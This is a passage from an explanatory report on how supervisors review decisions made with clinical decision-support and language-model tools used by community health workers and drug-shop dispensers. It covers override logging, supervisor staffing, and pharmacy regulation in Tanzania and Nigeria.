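The biggest change came in Rwamagana, a district in the east, where referrals fell from 79.8% of patients to 32.5%. Without Rwamagana, the overall fall shrinks from 14 percentage points to 9. Health workers in the other districts had previously referred between 51% and 59% of patients, so those in Rwamagana may have been sending too many people to clinics. But the old records contain neither the reasons for referral nor separate figures for the health workers who later joined the pilot, so the health workers in those records may not be comparable to those in the pilot.

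At the old rate, Rwamagana's health workers would have referred about 299 of the 375 people they screened. They referred 122 (32.5%), so about 177 people who would once have gone to a clinic stayed in their villages. The tool saved these people a journey if they all had mild illnesses, but if one in twenty was seriously ill, about nine missed the care they needed. Reviewers can't tell from the referral rate alone how many were seriously ill.

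Ngabonziza and colleagues report no evidence of harm among patients who stayed in the community, but they acknowledge that they had no follow-up data, so they had little chance of finding any. They list referral completion among the study's outcomes but give no figure for it, so it is also unclear what happened to the 1,373 referred patients.

Tuberculosis is the most worrying case. The tool's workflow sends anyone with symptoms of tuberculosis to a health facility for testing, but health workers kept 318 of the 431 people it flagged (74%) in the community. These could be overrides. Some of the 318 may instead have already been taking tuberculosis medicine at home under a health worker's supervision, which these workers also provide, or the software may have misclassified them. Ngabonziza and colleagues do not explain the number, although they credit the tool with preventing health workers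 from bypassing symptoms.

Health workers in Rwamagana kept 253 people in the community over four months, about 15 a week across the whole district, so following up with them would have been manageable. A visit or call a week later could have shown whether each person had recovered, gone to a clinic anyway or got worse.

### Questions that ASHABot passes to nurse-midwives

*ASHABot*, a WhatsApp chatbot for India's village health workers (ASHAs), has a formal route to a supervisor. The bot looks for an answer in a library of official guidelines and training material, and GPT-4 writes the reply. Twenty ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives used it for two months in Salumbar, a district of Rajasthan. The nurse-midwives have 18 months of training and supervise ASHAs across several villages.

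If the bot finds nothing in its library, it tells the ASHA that it has no answer and sends the question to several nurse-midwives, who can reply by text or voice message. Once it has at least three relevant replies, it returns the most common answer. If there are too few replies or a tie, it asks more nurse-midwives. New material enters the library after doctors on the research team approve it, and the bot may then be able to answer the same question next time.

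The vote protects against one supervisor's mistake, but it takes time. Suppose each nurse-midwife has a 50% chance of replying within an hour. If the bot sends the question to three of them, all three will reply in that time only one time in eight. If it sends the question to five, at least three will reply in time half the time, but it interrupts two more people. The vote therefore suits a question about a vaccination schedule better than one about a sick baby.

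In a pilot before the Salumbar study, testers asked 374 questions, and the bot failed to answer 75 of them. At three replies each, those 75 would need 225 messages from nurse-midwives. Most of the failures had non-medical causes, such as the software translating "ASHA" as if it were the ordinary Hindi word for "hope". When the developers tried other ways of giving the Hindi questions to the model, only 32 to 35 went unanswered, so better translation would cut supervisors' work by more than half.

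Nine of the bot's other 299 replies were wrong, three of them because of inconsistencies in government documents. Because the bot forwards a question only when it has no answer, no nurse-midwife would see mistakes like these in normal use. An earlier system for cataract patients had an expert check every answer, but the ASHABot team dropped that rule because nurse-midwives were already overstretched. At three nurse-midwife replies per question, checking everything would have taken 1,122 messages instead of 225.

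Even with the lighter rule, nurse-midwives worried about the extra work and about being held responsible for their answers, though most also learned something from giving them. ASHAs liked having somewhere private to ask basic or sensitive questions that they would hesitate to ask a supervisor, so a system that forwards such questions should hide who asked them.

### Staffing a line around the clock

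Keeping one supervisor available day and night takes about five full-time employees, because a year has 8,760 hours and each employee works perhaps 1,800 of them after holidays and sick leave. More are needed if there are too many calls for one supervisor to handle at a time.

Suppose 100 health workers each see ten patients over a ten-hour day, or 100 patients an hour in total. A call to a supervisor lasts ten minutes on average, and one supervisor covers the night. The waits below come from the standard queueing formula for calls that arrive at random and vary in length.

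| Share of patients leading to a call | Calls an hour | Supervisors on duty by day | Average wait | Employees needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 1 | 50 minutes | 5 |
| 5% | 5 | 2 | 2 minutes | 7 |
| 14% | 14 | 3 | 9 minutes | 9 |
| 14% | 14 | 4 | 2 minutes | 11 |
| 77% | 77 | 15 | 2 minutes | 34 |

The 14% matches the earlier example in which a dispenser passed 140 of 1,000 suggestions to a supervisor. The 77% is the share of patients the Kano health workers said they would have referred to a physician if they had not been in the study. Physicians there considered only 24% of patients seriously ill in the properly randomised part of the study, and 33% overall. If health workers call about every patient they are unsure about, a programme needs one supervisor for every three health workers.

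The first two rows show that keeping supervisors busy makes the service slow. A single supervisor who takes five calls an hour has ten minutes free each hour, but callers still wait 50 minutes on average because calls bunch together. Adding a second supervisor cuts the average wait to two minutes and leaves each of them idle more than half the time. If programmes fill that time with the supervisors' own patients, the supervisors are no longer free when a call comes. In a drug shop, a customer may not wait even nine minutes.

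Ethiopia has tried a live service on a national scale. In 2024, Last Mile Health and the health ministry set up ten call centres to advise health extension workers, as Sieger reported in *AI to the rescue* (2025). Last Mile Health's *AI in Service of Community Health* (2026) describes a case the service might handle, in which a well-trained health worker is unsure about a child whose symptoms fit both malaria and pneumonia. Dimagi's *40,000 Health Workers, One AI-Powered Lifeline* puts the number of these workers at 40,000, or 4,000 for each centre. If each worker made one ten-minute call a week, every centre would have to handle 667 hours of calls, enough to fill a working week for 17 people with no pause between calls. The partners have since built an AI-supported call centre called HEP Assist. An AI that answers the simple questions could shorten the queue, but somebody would still have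 to check a sample of its answers.

Qualified reviewers may be harder to find than to pay. EHA Clinics, the private company that runs the two Kano clinics, keeps a physician available by telemedicine at all times for its community clinic. Rural public programmes have few physicians to spare, and the nurse-midwives who supervise ASHAs do not always know the answer. Health workers may also have trouble calling for help. In a survey before Rwanda's screening tool was introduced, 32% of community health workers could not make a phone call on a smartphone. A toll-free number that works from a basic phone, like the one in the Nigerian trial, would avoid this problem.

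## Recording overrides and their reasons

If no supervisor can take a call while the patient waits, someone can still review the decision later, as long as the software recorded it. AIFYA, a tablet tool for newborn units in public hospitals in Bungoma County, western Kenya, requires users to record their decision on every piece of advice. Its users are mostly nurses, clinical officers and doctors, who have far more training than a dispenser.

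### A logged decision on every recommendation

AIFYA combines a language model based on GPT-4 with Kenya's national protocols for newborn care. The user enters the baby's vital signs, gestational age and other observations, and the software returns a checklist of recommendations, each linked to a page of the protocols. In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) explain that users must acknowledge, modify or reject each recommendation before continuing. The software logs every choice for supervisors, but the paper doesn't mention a field where users can record their reasons.

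Two neonatologists rated 118 of the recommendations, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 88 correct (75%), 18 partly correct (15%) and 12 incorrect (10%). A recommendation counted as incorrect if it was potentially unsafe or contrary to the guidelines. The researchers had picked the cases to cover common conditions and difficult doses, so the error rate in everyday use could be higher or lower.

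The links to the protocols give only limited protection against incorrect advice. The neonatologists judged that 113 of the 118 citations supported the recommendation, so at least seven of the 12 incorrect recommendations had a citation judged to support them. A nurse who followed one of those links would have found a real protocol passage that seemed to support the advice.

Kuria and colleagues acknowledge that their paper does not report what users did with any of this advice. Users may have rejected all 12 incorrect recommendations or none, and they may also have rejected many correct ones. The paper therefore does not evaluate the safeguard, although the software had logged the choices needed to do so. Of 33 users surveyed, 17 named over-dependence on the technology as their main concern, and analysing the log would have been a good way to find out whether they were right.

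The log would also have been short enough to read, since the tool handled about 12 babies a week if the lower of the paper's two totals is right. (The paper gives both 532 and 550 cases and variously reports two, three and four facilities. Its breakdown by hospital lists three, with 532 cases.) But, as with AI Consult's red alerts, a supervisor could not have told from "acknowledged" whether the nurse followed the advice.

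### Four million overrides in Riyadh

Far more data on override reasons come from two university hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where doctors received alerts based on fixed rules. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.4 million medicine alerts from June 2015 to December 2017. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them. For each override, the screen showed a menu of reasons to choose from, then a box for free text.

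| Entry | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Physician approved override" | 1,835,154 | 43.4% |
| "No overridden reason selected" | 1,594,313 | 37.7% |
| "Physician reviewed drug interaction" | 329,606 | 7.8% |
| "Physician clinical judgement" | 231,177 | 5.5% |
| Seven other menu entries | 228,032 | 5.4% |
| Free text | 13,461 | 0.3% |

The most common entry adds nothing, because a doctor who overrides an alert has already approved the override. No entry on the menu describes the patient. The free text was worse, as 68% of it was meaningless characters such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". That leaves about one override in a thousand with an explanation in words, and some of those explanations were no more informative than "allowed by doctor".

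The doctors had some excuse for not explaining every override, since few people would explain the same false alarm over and over. Together they overrode about 4,500 alerts a day, and 80% of all alerts warned of duplicate medicines. One correct prescription could set off several of these warnings if, for example, the doctor made up a 9 mg dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from tablets of different strengths.

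Alsaidan and colleagues recommend removing the "no reason" option, fitting the menu to each type of alert, and promising users confidentiality. Without that option, users might just choose "physician approved override" instead. Fitting the menu to the alert could achieve more. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) covers a hospital in Medina, also in Saudi Arabia, where the most common reasons for overriding drug interaction warnings were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%). Users may pick these reasons for convenience too, but a supervisor can at least check whether the monitoring took place.

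Most of the Riyadh overrides were probably harmless. Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 of them against the patients' records and judged 79.5% appropriate. They had deliberately included many rare alerts, and weighting the results by how often doctors overrode each type raises the figure to about 87%. The dangerous overrides were concentrated among allergy warnings, where the pharmacists faulted 14 of 37 overrides for one alert type and 21 of 37 for another. The recorded reasons would not help a supervisor find such cases among the four million overrides.

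### What a reviewer needs to judge an override

The share of overrides that reviewers consider appropriate varies widely, even for a single type of alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of doctors and other prescribers. The share in individual studies ranged from 82% to 98% for duplicate medicines, 83% to 100% for allergies, 12% to 87.5% for doses in patients with kidney disease, and 0% to 84% for drug interactions. The review's abstract gives slightly different limits. Riyadh's share for allergy alerts is well below the review's allergy range, so a type of warning that is safe to ignore in one hospital can be dangerous to ignore in another. A programme therefore can't use a figure from elsewhere to decide whether its own users override too often.

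Reviewers in these studies usually worked from written criteria for each type of alert and checked the stated reason against the patient's chart, including kidney function, earlier prescriptions and whether the patient had taken the same combination before. With that information, pairs of reviewers agreed closely, scoring 0.79 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The physicians who judged Penda's notes in Kenya agreed much less closely, but they had to look for any error in a whole consultation, which is a broader task.

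The chart matters because many override reasons are claims or promises. The most common reasons in the review were "patient has tolerated this before" and "will monitor". One doctor gave the first reason to override an allergy warning about the antibiotic vancomycin, and the patient developed a rash. The review found no confirmation that doctors who promised to monitor a patient had done so.

Distinguishing appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones is worthwhile. In one intensive care study in the review, there were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries for every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 for every 100 appropriate ones. Hindsight may explain some of this gap if the people judging the overrides knew which patients had come to harm.

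Drug shops don't keep patient charts, so someone reviewing an override may have only the log entry. The entry therefore has to record the facts of the case as well as the reason for the override.

### Five ways to ask for a reason

The table compares five designs for the busy dispenser in the Kibaha example, who rejects advice seven times a day. The times are assumed, not measured.

| Design | Cost to the dispenser | What a supervisor learns | How a user can game it |
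|---|---|---|---|
| No reason asked | None | Which advice users reject and how often | Accept the advice on screen, then do something else |
| Short list | 5 seconds each, under a minute a day | Reasons that are easy to count, but only those the designers thought of | Always pick the top entry or the safest-looking one |
| Free text | 1 minute each, 7 minutes a day | Unexpected reasons and details of the case | Type "x" |
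| Reason only for severe alerts | Up to 1 minute each, on few days | Details of the dangerous cases and nothing about the rest | Leave out the danger sign, so that no severe alert appears |
| Spoken note | 15 seconds each, under 2 minutes a day | The fullest account, in the dispenser's own language | Repeat a stock phrase |

Counting overrides without asking for reasons is an easy way to find the worst alerts. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, found that 11 of about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, accounted for nearly half of all overrides. But their dashboards did not show why overrides of one alert, about isolating infectious patients, jumped in April 2023. They had to interview staff, who connected the jump to the end of universal masking for COVID-19 and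 other changes. A drug-shop programme that did not record reasons would likewise have to phone the shops to learn why overrides had increased.

Logs can undercount overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes doctors who dropped a prescription after an alert and then entered the same one again. The first log entry looked like an accepted warning, so the researchers counted it as an override if an identical prescription followed within 48 hours.

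Short lists of override reasons work better if users can't easily avoid choosing one. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients at 15 American primary care clinics. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, and each time had to choose a reason such as "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". They could also click "remind me next visit" without giving a reason, and did so 182 times. Samal and colleagues suspect that some used this option as a workaround. In a drug shop, a "later" button on a referral prompt should count as an override, because a child who has had a convulsion, for example, needs care the same day.

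An "Other" option can also let users avoid giving a reason. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, American primary care providers chose it for 98 of 496 overrides but gave an explanation for only 18 of those.

Free text is valuable when people take the time to write it. The doctors in the blood pressure trial left 98 comments. One was just "x", but another recorded that the patient had reacted to the recommended type of medicine with angioedema, a dangerous swelling. That information could protect a patient. In a third comment, a doctor complained that the alert prevented them from starting the visit. This was a design fault, since the alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the record.

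Making people deal with an alert before they can continue can also cause errors. In the same trial, four patients seem to have ended up with a prescription that their doctor signed by mistake. A dispenser in a hurry might similarly press "accept" because it is the only button that doesn't open a form, and the log would then show agreement.

Nobody appears to have tested letting drug shop dispensers record their override reasons by voice. This would help dispensers who type slowly, but customers at the counter could hear them, and few dispensers would say aloud that a mother seemed confused or that they had wanted the sale. Automatic transcription would also need checking in local languages, since ASHABot had trouble with Hindi.

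A drug shop could sensibly use a short list of reasons for ordinary overrides, and a typed or spoken note only when the patient has a danger sign. The list should include "customer refused", "cannot pay" and "out of stock" as well as clinical reasons.

### A log entry for a declined referral

The following entry is invented for illustration. It continues the earlier example of the feverish two-year-old and the Nigerian vendor with a rule-based tool.

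| Field | Entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 0417, 12 March, 10:06 | Software |
| Shop and user | Shop 31, user B | Software |
| Patient | Girl, aged 2; mother's phone number held separately | Vendor |
| Findings | Fever for two days; one convulsion this morning | Vendor |
| Advice on screen | "Danger sign: refer to hospital now" (version 2.1) | Software |
| Vendor's own view | Agrees that the child needs hospital care | Vendor |
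| Decision | Mother declined the referral | Vendor |
| Main reason | Cannot pay for transport | Vendor, from a list |
| Note | "No fare. Husband has the money, back tonight." | Vendor, typed or spoken |
| Medicines sold | None | Vendor |
| Escalation | Called the nurse at 10:07; she spoke to the mother and arranged a motorcycle | Vendor |
| Outcome | Reached hospital at 10:55 | Hospital |
| Review | Mother confirmed the reason by phone; third refusal over fares this month; asked the programme for a transport fund | Supervisor, 13 March |

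The entry has separate fields for whether the medicine seller agreed with the advice and what the mother decided, so that her refusal isn't mistaken for the seller's clinical doubt. It keeps the exact wording of the advice and the version number, since developers may change the rule behind the advice before anyone reviews the case. For a language model, the log would have to store the whole reply, because the same question may produce a different answer the next day.

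The vendor already has to enter the patient's age and symptoms to get advice. The rest of the entry takes a few taps and two short notes, and she should call the nurse before completing it. She could still write "mother declined" about a child she never tried to refer, so the supervisor phones the mother and the entry records what the shop sold.

### Whether anyone reads the log

The best evidence that somebody reads override reasons and acts on them comes from a large teaching hospital in Leuven, Belgium. Doctors there must type a reason and confirm it with a password only when they override a warning of a "very severe" drug interaction. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,409 such warnings in two years, about one for every 110 prescriptions. By comparison, in Riyadh there were 87 alerts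 of all kinds for every 100 medicines ordered.

So few overrides needed a reason that pharmacists could read the reasons given. They reviewed 14,320, about 23 a working day, as part of a wider daily check of prescriptions that took half of one full-time post. They saw no need to act on 96.8%. In the other 453 cases they advised the doctor to change or monitor the treatment. Doctors accepted 79.2% of this advice, which is about one accepted recommendation for every 40 reasons read.

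The pharmacists also checked whether the reasons were true. Doctors who overrode a warning about two blood thinners usually wrote that the patient would not be taking both at once. Among 8,159 overrides of that warning, the pharmacists found 88 patients whose prescriptions did overlap, and the doctors accepted the pharmacists' advice every time. Van De Sijpe and colleagues did not measure whether this prevented any injuries. The reviews also revealed a fault in the software, which gave a warning whenever a doctor prescribed the two medicines within a week of each other, even if one replaced the other.

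Other hospitals collect reasons for overrides but seldom use them. Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee wrote 85,886 comments on alerts in a year, an average of 239 per alert. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, say that reviews of alerts do not usually consider such comments. Yet comments can expose faults quickly. They cite an alert that recommended insulin for emergency patients. Doctors often overrode it, commenting that the patient was already on insulin. Researchers followed this up and found that the alert was failing to detect some earlier doses.

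Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the comments on eight alerts, and five experts rated its summaries as more complete than those of two physicians (3.4 against 2.7 out of 5). Such summaries could help a programme with few staff to improve its software, but they would not help an individual patient, because a summary such as "some families could not pay for transport" doesn't identify the child who stayed at home.

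There seems to be no published example of anyone routinely reviewing drug-shop sellers' override reasons, and experience with other shop records is discouraging. In *Antimicrobial stewardship in private pharmacies in Wakiso district, Uganda*, pharmacy staff said that the regulator had long since stopped collecting their books of antibiotic sales, so keeping them was no longer a priority. But many still tracked stock, expiry dates and sales because they used those figures themselves. Dispensers would be more likely to keep an override log if they also got something from it, such as a message that a child they referred had reached the clinic.

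Lack of time is also an obstacle to keeping records. In *Psychotropic drugs in Nepal*, retailers, who must write down each sale of a psychiatric medicine and get the customer's signature, said they could not keep up at busy hours. The regulator found complete records in only 50–60% of pharmacies, and some retailers had stopped selling the medicines. A dispenser faced with a long override form might stop using the software for complicated cases, where it could help most.

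A narrow log would be manageable. Drug shops in Afya-Tek made about 131 referrals a month. If customers or dispensers declined another 131, a reviewer would have about five entries to read each working day for the whole district. If all 110 shops instead logged seven overrides a day, the reviewer would have 770 to read daily. A small random sample of the ordinary overrides could reveal common misunderstandings, but it would rarely include a dangerous override. At Leuven's rate, a reviewer would need to sample more than 90 overrides to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that called for action.

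### Fear that the log will be used as evidence

No published study appears to have asked dispensers whether they would fear punishment for what they enter in an override log, but research on inspections and reporting in Uganda gives reason to expect that they would. *Regulatory inspection of registered private drug shops in East-Central Uganda* describes inspection there as "authoritarian" and concerned mainly with whether shops obey the rules, although nurses in one district said inspectors advised sellers whose shops were disorganised. In *Perceptions and practices on substandard and falsified medicines in humans and animals*, some people in group discussions were afraid to report fake medicines because officials might pass their names to the sellers. Reporting someone else is more dangerous than explaining one's own decision, but in both cases honesty depends on who will see the record.

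A frightened dispenser can enter "customer refused" for every override, and the log would look complete and plausible to a supervisor even if the reasons were false. One remedy is to let a clinical supervisor see individual entries while the inspector sees only district totals. Confidentiality can't be absolute, though, because the supervisor must be able to stop a shop that repeatedly sells medicine for convulsing children instead of referring them. The programme should tell dispensers about that exception before they make their first entry.

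A programme could also test whether fear is distorting its log by interviewing a sample of customers as they leave, as TESTsmART did in Lagos and western Kenya. If most declined referrals are logged as the customer's choice, but few of those customers remember anyone suggesting a hospital, the logged reasons are unreliable.

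## What laws, guidelines and pharmacy councils require

Hiding individual override entries from inspectors may be illegal in Tanzania. The Government of Tanzania's *Pharmacy (Accredited Drugs Dispensing Outlets) (Standards and Ethics for Dispensation of Medicines)* (2019), the main regulations for ADDOs, allow the Pharmacy Council to demand a shop's dispensing register. Anyone who withholds information that an inspector may lawfully require, or knowingly misleads an inspector, risks a fine of at least 500,000 shillings, up to six months in prison, or both. The regulations don't mention decision support, so it is unclear whether inspectors can demand a log kept on a phone. A programme would need the Council's written agreement before promising dispensers confidentiality, because an accurate entry such as "sold amoxicillin, no prescription" records an offence.

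### What a Tanzanian drug shop may sell

An ADDO may sell general sale medicines (such as paracetamol), over-the-counter medicines, and a limited list of prescription medicines that includes common antibiotics such as amoxicillin and doxycycline. The lists are in the Government of Tanzania's *Tanzania Food, Drugs and Cosmetics (Scheduling of Medicines) Regulations, 2015* (2015).

The 2019 regulations forbid an ADDO to sell these antibiotics without a prescription, although researchers disagree on whether such sales are allowed. A dispenser who breaks this rule faces a fine of one million shillings, which is 25 times the annual fee for the shop's permit. Tanzania's *Pharmacy (Prescription Handling and Control) Regulations, 2020* set a heavier maximum penalty for anyone who sells a prescription medicine without a valid prescription: a fine of five million shillings, twelve months in prison,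 or both.

The rules for the standard malaria treatment, artemether-lumefantrine, are harder to turn into software because it is unclear whether ADDOs may sell it. The 2015 lists place it among the medicines that pharmacies can sell without a prescription, and not among the ADDO prescription medicines. The 2019 regulations define "over the counter" medicines as everything in that pharmacy schedule, so an ADDO could sell it. But the same reading would let ADDOs sell insulin and heparin, a blood thinner, which are also in the schedule. If the drafters meant only the part of the schedule headed "over the counter", artemether-lumefantrine does not count as over the counter. The regulator can change the lists and may have done so since 2015, so a developer should get the current list and a ruling on such cases from the regulator, and record the list's date in the software.

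### Accurate advice that a dispenser may not follow

A language model might recommend salbutamol, which opens the airways, for a wheezing child. The 2015 lists classify salbutamol as a prescription medicine that ADDOs may not sell, so a dispenser could not lawfully supply it even if the mother had a prescription. This would be true however accurate the software was, and even if the dispenser were a nurse or clinical officer.

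The table applies the Tanzanian regulations to advice that software might plausibly give.

| Advice on the screen | Legal position in an ADDO | What the dispenser can do |
|---|---|---|
| Give oral rehydration salts | General sale medicine | Sell them |
| Give artemether-lumefantrine | No prescription needed, but the regulations are unclear about ADDOs | Sell it if the regulator has confirmed that ADDOs may |
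| Give amoxicillin | On the ADDO list, prescription needed | Sell it with a prescription, otherwise refer |
| Give salbutamol | Not on the ADDO list | Refer |
| Lower the prescribed dose | Only a pharmacist may adjust it, after consulting the prescriber | Contact the prescriber |
| Do a malaria test | Laboratory services forbidden | Refer, unless the Council has approved testing |

To keep its advice lawful, an app has to check that each medicine it suggests is on the permitted list and, where one is required, that the customer has a prescription. Afya-Tek's drug-shop app follows the official lists, but these include amoxicillin, which requires a prescription.

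The regulations are vaguer about diagnosis. Dispensers may not provide clinical services or prescribe, but they may offer "limited patient advisory activities and counseling". The regulations also list "determining the indication, safety and effectiveness of therapy" among a shop's services. A tool that names a probable illness could therefore count as either a permitted or a prohibited service. The Council can approve additional services, so the safest course is to ask for approval before launching a tool that diagnoses patients or reads tests.

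If the software withholds unlawful advice, a dispenser may still sell amoxicillin for a child with pneumonia when the clinic is closed, but without any help with the dose. A remote prescriber could offer a lawful alternative, because the Government of Tanzania's 2020 regulations accept electronic prescriptions. The prescriber would have to give their registration number and telephone number, the health facility's details and the child's weight, among other things. Escalation to the prescriber would make the sale lawful, but it would make the sale safer only if the prescriber assessed the child instead of signing whatever the software suggested.

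Dispensers also need a way to log "not allowed to sell" as an override reason. Otherwise, a supervisor may conclude that a dispenser is rejecting good clinical advice and send her for retraining, when the fault is in the software's medicine list.

### Records and referrals in Tanzania

Dispensers must record each patient's name, address, age and sex, the diagnosed disease, the medicine and dose, and the health facility the patient attended. The shop must keep this register for five years, and failing to comply can bring a fine of 700,000 shillings. The official form has a column for remarks but none for software advice or the reason for rejecting it. A digital override log would therefore add to the dispenser's record-keeping unless the Council accepted it as part of the register.

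Patient confidentiality limits where a dispenser can send the log. Tanzania's 2019 regulations allow a dispenser to disclose patient information only with the patient's authorisation or where the law requires it. A dispenser would therefore probably need the patient's permission before typing their name and symptoms into a language model on a company's server, or identifying them in a call to a remote doctor.

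The 2019 regulations do not expressly require dispensers to refer patients. They do require dispensers to put patients' needs first and to collaborate with other health workers, and breaching these general duties is professional misconduct. The separate dispensing guidelines may add more duties. Still, the law is much clearer about sales than about danger signs, and the most important instruction a drug-shop app can give, to refer at once, has the weakest legal backing. Selling amoxicillin without a prescription is a defined offence with a fixed fine. If a dispenser sells a fever medicine to the mother of a convulsing child and sends them home, the Council would have to argue that the dispenser broke a general duty of care.

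### The clinic as inspector and prescriber

Ward-level committees must inspect ADDOs at least every three months. One regulation requires district inspections every quarter, while another requires two a year. Regional and national officials can also inspect ADDOs.

One of the ward inspectors is the head of a government health centre or dispensary. A dispenser may therefore have to refer patients to the person who inspects her shop, and question prescriptions written by that person or their staff. The Malawian dispensers who feared being seen as "policing" a clinician were not also inspected by that clinician. However, the regulations allow a peer or anyone else the Council chooses to supervise a shop. A programme could use this provision to appoint a clinical supervisor who has no inspection powers.

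Since 2020, a prescription has had to include the prescriber's telephone number, and a dispenser has had to consult the prescriber about discrepancies or corrections. Failing to consult the prescriber is professional misconduct, even though a dispenser cannot make a busy clinician answer the phone. Dispensers in Kibaha described this kind of escalation as impossible.

A pharmacist who wants to adjust a prescription must complete a form much like an override log. The pharmacist ticks a reason for the change, such as the dose, an allergy or a drug interaction, or writes in another. The form also records how the pharmacist consulted the prescriber, what the prescriber thought and what the pharmacist finally did. Programmes could adapt this form for software advice, since the regulator has already approved it for a similar purpose. ADDO dispensers cannot use it to change a prescription themselves.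 If software shows a dispenser that a dose is too high for a child, she can call the prescriber but cannot correct the dose.

### What Nigerian vendors may sell

Nigeria's *Pharmacy Council of Nigeria (Establishment) Act, 2022* provides for registers of patent medicine shops and for inspections. The Council keeps the register of licensed vendors and appoints the inspectors, according to its *Guidelines for Registration of Pharmacists and Pharmaceutical Premises* (2024).

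Vendors may stock and sell only approved medicines. An older edition of the Federal Ministry of Health's *Approved Patent Medicines List* also requires them to sell medicines in their original packs, strips or bottles. Therefore, a dosing tool should not tell a vendor to count loose tablets out of a large tin. Medical World Nigeria's *PCN medicine vendors to sell only listed drugs* reports that the Council threatened to confiscate unlisted products and seal the shops that sold them.

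A Nigerian vendor's licence does not cover antibiotics, so a vendor advised to give amoxicillin has to send the customer elsewhere. A Tanzanian dispenser can follow the same advice if the customer has a prescription. Software that works lawfully in Tanzania would therefore need a different medicine list, and often a different final step, in Nigeria. Nigeria's list of approved medicines covers only what vendors may sell, so a developer would also need the Council's current licence conditions to find out what vendors must record and when they must refer customers.

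Enforcement can be severe. The Pharmacy Council of Nigeria's *From the Registrars Desk August 2026* (2026) reports that a national team inspected 603 premises in Cross River State over four days in July 2026 and sealed 505. The team sealed 159 of the 216 vendors' shops it inspected, or 74%, although it may have chosen areas where it expected to find violations. At about 150 premises a day, inspectors would have had no time to read through override reasons. But a vendor who expects such an inspection has good reason not to enter an unlawful sale in the software.

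The common violations the Council lists include trading without a valid licence, poor storage and unauthorised access to controlled medicines. A programme that offers software to every medicine shop that wants it could therefore support sales by unlicensed shops. Checking the Council's register before giving a vendor an account would reduce this risk.

### National rules on AI in health

PATH describes regulation of AI in health in poorer countries as "often limited or absent". Its examples show some of the questions that remain open. In Rwanda, pilots of voice-based language models raised the question of who was accountable when the AI's advice conflicted with national referral protocols. In Nigeria, the telephone assistant for health extension workers led to debate about data sovereignty because outside partners managed the cloud systems that stored the clinical conversations.

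PATH's most detailed African example is South Africa, where the medicines regulator issued its first guidance on AI medical devices in 2025. Manufacturers must classify each tool by risk, document its algorithms and validation, and show that it is safe and beneficial for local patients. After launch, they must monitor it for unsafe outputs and for drift, meaning a gradual change in performance. These duties fall on the manufacturer, who can change the software, rather than on the person using it at the counter. They don't apply in Tanzania or Nigeria, but regulators there could adopt similar ones.

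Kenya's National AI Strategy for 2025–2030 and India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 are policy papers, not laws. The Indian guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents, but a developer who failed to report an incident would not break the law merely by departing from the guidelines. The Tanzanian pharmacy regulations, by contrast, set out offences, fines and appeals. Where a country has no law on AI in health, its medicines law still applies to any sale the software recommends.

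### World Health Organization guidance

The World Health Organization's (WHO) 2019 guideline on digital interventions recommends decision support on mobile devices for health workers only for tasks already within their scope of practice. WHO had community and facility health workers in mind, but the principle suits drug shops well. Software should help dispensers do their permitted work more safely, and should not be used to give them doctors' work without a change in the law.

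In its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health, WHO calls for people to remain in control of medical decisions. Its later guidance on large multimodal models, which include the language models behind medical chatbots, makes more than 40 recommendations to governments, technology companies and healthcare providers. It warns that health workers may overlook a model's errors or leave difficult choices to the model.

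None of this guidance is binding. A ministry can write it into law, and a donor can make it a condition of funding, but a dispenser cannot rely on it in a dispute with an inspector. It is also written mainly for institutions. A drug shop with one employee has no committee to choose the software, test it or decide when to stop using it, so someone outside the shop has to do this.

### When Article 14 of the EU AI Act would apply

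The European Union's AI Act offers a more detailed model. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the danger of over-reliance, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so an override button alone would meet only some of the Act's oversight requirements.

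These duties do not apply yet. An amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and would probably apply to most diagnostic software.

The Act would seldom apply to an African drug shop. It would not cover a tool that a Nigerian company sells only to Nigerian vendors. A European company that exports a tool to Tanzania without offering it in the EU would probably also not have the provider's duties, because those depend on placing the system on the EU market or putting it into service there. If the company sells the same tool in Europe, Tanzanian users may benefit from its design but gain no rights under the Act. The Act could apply if an organisation based in the EU operates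 the tool itself, or if someone uses the tool's output in the EU. A European institute that runs a drug-shop programme should therefore take legal advice.

The Act would probably not cover a purely rule-based app like Afya-Tek's, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. But a dispenser can defer to a fixed rule as readily as to a trained model, so a national regulator that wanted to protect patients from over-reliance would do better to cover both.

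### Who answers for a mistake

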